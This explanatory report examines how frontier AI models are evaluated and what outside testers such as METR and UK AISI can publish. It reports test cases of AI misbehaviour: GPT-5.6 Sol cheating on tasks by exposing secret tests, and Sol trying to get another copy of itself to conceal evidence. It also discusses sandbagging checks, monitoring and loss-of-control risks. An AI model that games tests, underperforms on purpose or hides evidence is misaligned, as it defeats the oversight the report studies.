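# What the public loses when tests of frontier AI models become government secrets

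## Who tests frontier models and what they publish

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several organisations run evaluations on these models before and after release, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. The results matter most in fields where a model could help someone do serious harm, especially cyberattack and biology. Test results that show what a model can or cannot do are capability evidence. They are also public evidence if anyone can read them in enough detail to check, compare or dispute them.

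Much capability evidence is never published, and in June 2026 the US government's testing centre stopped publishing reports. How much the public lost depends on what information it was getting before, who provided it, and on what terms.

### The testers and how they get in

Developers test their models first and do the most testing, because they hold the models and need nobody's permission. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them, and outside assessors can support either stage. When the developer releases the model, it also publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

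METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent nonprofit evaluator, relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access from them. The British government's institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance, so nonprofit and government testing are not entirely separate. Other outside testers do take developers' money. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment that doesn't depend on their results, and some decline it.

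METR, a nonprofit, depends heavily on AI companies for its testing. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family. Testers need the developer's cooperation to evaluate a model before its release, after which anyone can test it without asking.

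The two government institutes that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which works on shared methods. Government testers can use secret knowledge about who might attack and how, which makes their tests more realistic but is also one reason they cannot publish everything. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, its parent agency, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

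*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit. But individual contracts set the practical terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes those terms as "rarely visible to the public" and adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

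Testers usually reach the model remotely through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts and collect answers. The version they test matters a great deal because a finished product refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it measures those refusals as well as the model's underlying ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, therefore asked for a "helpful-only" version (one that answers even harmful requests), the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testing staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes similar kinds of access: early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and, for some testers, the model's raw reasoning text.

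Testers also have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The two did different work, so these figures don't show a trend. Still, UK AISI estimated that its most thorough tier of testing could take several weeks.

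In a newer arrangement, outside testers work within the developer. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and count it as the first at a frontier developer.

### From the test to the reader

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on decisions made after the test. METR (2026) ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3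 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the suite can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

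The public knows all this because METR wrote its own report. A report by the evaluator gives the most detail, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve this one. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Some of METR's reports involve no new tests. METR (2026), for example, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with the help of non-public material from the company.

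A result can also reach readers as a paragraph in the developer's system card, where the developer chooses the wording and figures. A card that gave only "11.3 hours" for Sol would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about how much METR knew.

A tester can also pool material from several companies or models and publish an aggregate report later. METR did this in its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire. Charnock and colleagues report that the companies let METR publish without their approval, although METR left out some supporting context and did not mark each omission. Pooling may bring out findings that no company would release under its own name, but readers often can't trace a finding back to a particular model.

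Finally, the result may go into a private memo to the developer or a ministry. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the release. METR later redacted some of the context around that memo from the public version, as its staff member Lucas Sato explained in an online comment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with government bodies such as the national institutes. A developer may also promise its government a warning that it doesn't promise the public in the same form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that provides for public summaries and a separate notice to the US government.

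The memo has an advantage over a public report on launch day because it can reach the developer while there is still time to change something. But it doesn't let outsiders check the tester's reasoning. A bare announcement that a test took place doesn't help much either. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could create a false sense of security, since readers may assume that the model did well simply because it was tested.

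### Why results stay private, and who can release them

Outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its own. They require a tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The confidential material includes unreleased models, their outputs, any work the tester produced with them, and the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI can waive these restrictions, and a law or court order can override them. Some also lapse automatically. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lifts it for results from a version OpenAI has made generally available.

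That last exception is narrower than it looks, because the best tests of dangerous capabilities use versions without safeguards, which never go on sale. On a plain reading of the excerpts, results from those tests stay confidential after launch unless OpenAI agrees to release them or the two years run out.

Trade secrets last longer, but the secrecy can end if the company that owns the information releases it or a rival works it out independently. Typical examples are training methods and the design of internal monitoring. The same sentence can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing finding, which makes redaction difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule for embedded assessments, which Charnock and colleagues take up. Under this rule, the developer may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and other parties'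 confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Some content is dangerous no matter who owns it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default but to withhold datasets with hazardous contents, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into later models' training data and make the test unreliable. Nobody has formal authority over this kind of restriction, so whoever has the material decides, usually the tester and the developer together. Their decision can change because a method for defeating a safeguard loses most of its danger once the developer has fixed the flaw, though a recipe for a pathogen remains dangerous.

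A government's formal secrecy rules restrict classified information to people with a security clearance. Neither the tester nor the developer can lift that restriction, even when the finding concerns the developer's own product. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 gives the power to declassify to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, and others with delegated authority. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings. However, much of what a government keeps to itself is confidential without being classified, which means an official has chosen not to publish it and could reverse that decision at any time.

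Governments also protect the advice that officials give before a decision. A memo that recommends delaying a model's release may qualify even if none of it is classified. The agency can disclose such advice whenever it chooses. In the United States, a court can order it to do so, and the protection for internal deliberation ends after 25 years. In Britain, the Information Commissioner can order disclosure when the public interest favours it. American courts generally do not extend the protection to purely factual material, so a table of scores should be easier to obtain than the recommendation based on it, unless another restriction applies.

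A single finding can be covered by a contract, commercially sensitive and classified at once, in which case the developer's consent alone is not enough to publish it.

### A checklist for what reaches the public

Testers have not agreed on what a published result should contain. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Members of the international network discussed what evaluators should share and withhold, and the AI Security Institute recorded this as an open question.

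The most detailed reporting standard so far covers chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the evaluators built and scored the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what its performance is compared with, and how the evaluators interpret the result. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can omit it without losing points by giving it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement about it.

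Twenty-eight criteria are too many for comparing a blog post with a paragraph in a system card. Eight items will do:

1. The exact model version. One name can cover several. Sato had to clarify in a comment that METR's GPT-5 report was about gpt-5-thinking.
2. The access given, including which safeguards were active during the test.
3. The tasks and their number. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions, which made it harder. A reader who doesn't know this will compare the score with the wrong scores.
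4. Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing effort that the testers used to draw out the model's best performance. Without it nobody can tell a weak model from a weak attempt.
5. Scores with their uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better.
6. A baseline, from people or from an earlier model. "Above human average" means little until the reader knows which humans.
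7. The tester's own conclusion, as distinct from the developer's paraphrase of it.
8. Who could edit or block publication.

The first seven items condense STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers' reports, so the seventh item here gives more weight to the outside tester's own account. The eighth item has no counterpart in STREAM's summary list of criteria. It is closer to ISED's request that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, and to the recommendation by Charnock and colleagues that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether redactions affect their conclusions. It is included because a report can appear to meet the other seven criteria even after someone has removed its worst finding.

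STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a poor test with thorough documentation scores well. An excellent evaluation in a classified laboratory would meet none of the eight items as far as the public could tell, though it could still have served the officials who read it. Version 1 covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cyberattack and AI research. Researchers have already used STREAM to assess system cards.

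### The missing denominator

Readers can use the checklist to compare METR's posts, system cards, and British and American reports, and to ask what information is lost when one of them stops. The checklist can't measure everything the tests found, because outsiders can't count the unpublished findings or judge how serious they are.

Some of this secrecy is deliberate. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal code name, which staff use even with colleagues who know who the developer is. It also warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since a few such denials would let outsiders work out the rest by elimination. UK AISI has used one code name for each main company and another for each pre-release exercise. These precautions are sensible, and developers would presumably share less without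 them. But they also leave outsiders unable to tell why a tester has published nothing about a model. METR, for example, may never have tested the model, may have tested it and found nothing of interest, or may have found something it could not publish.

CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations is a rare official total, but the announcement didn't list them. Even a list would be of limited use, because one finding about a biological weapon could matter more than all the others. The published results are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Charnock and colleagues suspect that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. These concerns suggest that the unpublished results are worse than the published ones, but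 they could also be routine checks of minor updates that nobody thought worth writing up. The available clues are indirect (notes about redactions, totals in official announcements, private results that a tester publishes later), and nearly all of them exist because an insider decided to release them.

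## METR's published reports on named models

METR publishes raw scores and analysis code along with its conclusions, so outsiders can recalculate and dispute its best-known figures, which are time horizons. A time horizon such as "five hours" depends on several measurements and judgement calls, and understanding them makes the weak points of METR's reports easier to see.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

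METR first measures how long people take to finish each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When a task has no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or timings from its own quality checks, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

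The AI model then attempts the tasks, using software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. METR first adjusts this set-up on a small group of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate group, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR uses automatic searches and human readers to look for runs in which the model cheated, and several reviewers settle the final scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

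Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which in this case slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

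The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a 50% horizon of nearly five hours and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and halving five hours about three and a half times gives 27 minutes. So β is ln 4 divided by 3.5, or about 0.4, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about two thirds. On this curve, the model has roughly a 72% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a ten-hour task.

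Because the slope is so gentle, small changes in the scores change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5's success rate on five-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would double to ten hours. A few extra successes on long tasks can therefore look like a large gain in ability, which helps explain why METR's intervals are so wide.

A five-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people five hours. The model itself typically works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The figure doesn't apply to everything a person can do in five hours, because METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different absolute horizons, and AI agents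 did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Even within the software tasks, 50% is an average. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was mainly concerned with loss of control, particularly whether the model could automate AI research. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with safeguards removed. It also supplied the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up its Codex coding agent, and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire.

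METR ran Sol on the current version of its task suite and got the three estimates described earlier, from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate partly reflects the test. Excluding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

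METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's benchmark scores. Readers can check the trend themselves, but METR depended on OpenAI, the company it was assessing, for the scores.

METR also reported that Sol showed substantial situational awareness, meaning that it reasoned about METR's test environment. OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found all this somewhat reassuring. It argued that Sol misbehaved openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and OpenAI told outsiders, so the same monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour, such as a model systematically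 seeking power.

That argument depends on worse behaviour being about as visible as the behaviour OpenAI caught. A model skilled enough to hide its aims would leave a cleaner record than Sol's, and METR writes that it could become *more* worried if future models misbehave much less. METR also says that no traditional pre-release test can settle the matter, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

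### GPT-5 and the checklist

METR developed much of this approach on GPT-5 in August 2025. It considered threats including automated AI research and rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside its developer's control. The assessment left out misuse, persuasion, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, so it is not a general safety verdict.

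METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two ways it checked whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review suggested that strategic underperformance was unlikely, but it also found many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

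METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. Sato later listed the redactions: details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from GPT-5's reasoning, and context about the interim report. Sato wrote that no redaction affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight. Sato may well be right, but the first two redactions removed material supporting the two checks on underperformance, so readers had to rely more on METR's judgement on that question.

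In November 2025, METR used its GPT-5 findings to make a shorter argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (75 to 350 minutes) and called the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. It could rely on the earlier findings because it believed that nothing critical to risk had changed in the model's architecture or training incentives, a belief that is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to verify.

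The checklist gives these results for the two main reports:

| Item | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version | Partly met: Sato clarified it afterwards | Partly met: METR had two versions and doesn't state which one produced the estimates |
| 2. Access | Partly met: METR redacted details of OpenAI's assurances | Met |
| 3. Tasks and number | Met | Partly met: METR names the suite and describes it elsewhere |
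| 4. Elicitation | Met: METR thought a larger token budget might have helped | Partly met: METR names the agent software but gives no token budget |
| 5. Scores with uncertainty | Met | Met |
| 6. Baseline | Met: human times and earlier models | Met: human times and the long-term trend |
| 7. Tester's own conclusion | Met | Met |
| 8. Who could edit or block | Met | Met |

A token budget limits how much text a model may process and produce during an attempt. If a partly met item counts as half, the GPT-5 report scores 7 out of 8 and the Sol report 6.5, a difference too small to mean much. Both reports get full marks on the last item because METR disclosed OpenAI's power over the text, and they would get the same marks if OpenAI had used that power heavily.

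### Forecasts, criticism and corrections

Forecasters soon used the figures. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was evidence against those arguments.

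METR's figures also led one forecaster to conclude that she had erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In January 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative less than two months after making it. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so this measurement alone couldn't rule out a modest improvement.

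Cotra already worked at METR by then, and METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff, so fairly few people make and use these numbers. However, the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, and offers it to others, including at least one government unit (METR, 2026).

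Critics have focused on how few tasks support the newest estimates. The Decoder pointed readers to a critique by Shashwat Goel and wrote that the test "only covers 14 samples". That figure may refer to the tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models, since the whole suite has well over a hundred. The shortage is worse for longer tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

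In early 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger task suite that added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. It acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). The revision made progress look much faster. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, METR had previously estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, and the new figures suggested tenfold growth. Scores from different versions of the suite aren't directly comparable. Sato has explained that METR therefore draws each chart from a single version, and that it retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet after an earlier update.

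METR also corrects its mistakes in public. In March 2026 it fixed an error that had affected its measurements, in the regularization, a part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme slopes. An evaluator that released only a headline number could have made the same mistake without any outsider knowing. Later in March, METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how modelling choices change the results. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR noted on the chart that its suite's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

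In November 2026 METR again updated its tests to keep pace with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evidence on work related to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the second half of their title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting by Newsroom America (2026), *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design tasks, however, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

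The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding needs much more work. OpenAI had reported a similar gap that week, with its models doing worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Open-ended tests address a fair criticism of the old ones but are somewhat less transparent. Anyone with the raw data can refit a curve to automatically scored tasks, but it's much harder to check whether METR's staff were right to find an evaluation useless. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain difficult to establish.

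### Access, independence and the right to publish

METR acknowledged early on, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that its future as an auditor depended partly on whether companies were keen to give it the access it needed. In September 2026, METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a budget version of a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. A time-horizon evaluation alone takes at least one to two weeks, so ten business days leaves little room to rerun a failed test or investigate a surprising result.

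METR called its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary. It assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not check whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy, or whether the model had any particular alignment properties. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for the system card. The sign-off means that METR stands by the published wording, but readers can't see what changed from the draft.

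METR has published criticism of developers even though they control its access to their models. In May 2026 it said that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which is some evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end access.

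METR's funding also gives it some protection. It refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. With that much money, METR doesn't need payments from developers, but it still needs access to their unreleased models. It also has to keep its partners' trust in its security. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

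METR also keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests an open model through an outside provider, it requires that provider to retain no data. Both measures lower the risk that the tasks will end up in a future model's training data. Because some tasks are private, outsiders can recheck the curve but can't inspect every task for flaws, so they depend on METR to find the bad ones, as it did for Time Horizon 1.1.

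METR's list of published estimates has gaps. Its stated policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, but it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, the list still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity, which could plausibly explain the gaps, but outsiders can't tell which of these models it had tried to measure.

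METR's main response to these limits has been to seek deeper access to developers and clearer rights to describe what it leaves out. In October 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. For the earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. So even a developer with no veto over the conclusions could limit the evidence that readers saw for them.

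METR tested this arrangement on a larger scale in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic offered training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and staff interviews. It could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redactions. METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it didn't want to help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

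According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

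Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Both statements can be true, because AI might account for most of a doubling without having doubled the pace by itself. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Most of the evidence that might settle the disagreement is redacted. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

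## What system cards say about outside tests

METR can publish its own account of a test, but most outside testing reaches the public, if at all, through the developer's system card. Researchers have studied what developers promise to disclose, what they report, and whether they act on what outsiders find.

### Three studies of disclosure

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 developers' safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. They used 65 weighted criteria, scoring each from 0% when the company didn't mention a practice to 100% when it met the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some companies did much better on transparency about evaluation results, with Anthropic at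 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft each at 64%, and Google DeepMind at 43%, though the lowest score was 0%. But all 12 scored 0% on one part of that measure, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

That zero means no developer had made the promise, but it doesn't show that any of them had suppressed a report. SaferAI didn't score system cards because they vary so much, even between one company's models. But a framework can be a poor guide to what a company later publishes. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a system card (also called a model card). The scores are also somewhat dated, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had assessed. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

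Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found public reporting "sparse and inconsistent". Developers often mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, left out their methods, or didn't name them. Google DeepMind frequently referred to outside assessments without naming the assessors. The deepest outside access Brundage and colleagues knew of was in tests by METR, Apollo Research (another independent evaluator) and the British and American institutes. That access consisted of remote testing, some non-public documents, the model's reasoning text, versions with fewer safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Brundage and colleagues relied on published literature and, where there was none, on their own experience. They didn't count system cards, so their paper can't show how common each failing is.

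They also reported that the quality of reporting had declined "by some analyses". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives examples of companies disclosing less than they had the year before. OpenAI had stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta disclosed the type of hardware it used but not the amount. These examples concern general openness rather than outside tests. The comparison between years also needs some care, because the index's staff prepared the 2025 reports for two of the nine companies compared, whereas all nine had prepared their own in 2024. Rules may be part of the problem, since *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on how to report an audit rigorously.

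*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looks for public evidence that companies acted on outside findings. The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

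The 86% may include flaws that companies fixed quietly, because a response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. The sample also left out private reports. Brundage and colleagues note that developers addressed safety issues that the British and American institutes found in pre-deployment evaluations. A system card could easily record such a fix, so vague cards probably push the Belfer figure up.

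The three studies broadly agree, but they aren't independent. Casper and two SaferAI researchers, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also worked on the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues. Several of their co-authors on that paper work at METR or Apollo Research. They know outside testing first-hand and also have an interest in there being more of it.

### Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview

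Claude Mythos Preview illustrates these complaints. Anthropic published its system card on April 7, 2026, but offered the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other outsiders couldn't test it, so the public depended much more on what Anthropic and the early testers chose to publish.

The card has more than 240 pages, and Anthropic reported many of its own tests in detail. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from a public cybersecurity benchmark in all ten trials. It scored 0.83 on 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software vulnerabilities, up from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a trial with biologists, 12 participants who had the model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, out of a possible 18. Ten participants with Opus 4.6 had averaged 6.6, and nobody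 produced a complete protocol.

Outsiders contributed to several of Anthropic's own tests by supplying questions, expertise or grading. SecureBio provided a virology test with images, on which the model scored 0.574 and human experts averaged 0.221. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, graded eight attempts at a biological design problem that 57 people had tried since 2018, and the model nearly matched the leading experts. More than a dozen specialists tested whether the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, which meant the model would save an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. For many of these tests, Anthropic stated what result it would consider notable.

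Anthropic gave fewer of these details for tests that outsiders ran themselves.

### Two accounts of the cyber tests

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is the most detailed account by an outside tester. It describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. One range had 32 steps, and UK AISI estimated it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

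The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. UK AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and found that performance was still rising at that limit, so the result may understate what the model could do with more tokens. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

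Publishing comparisons with other models also let journalists put the result in context. UC Today pointed out that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" tasks, roughly the same as other frontier models. It outperformed them on longer and harder tasks.

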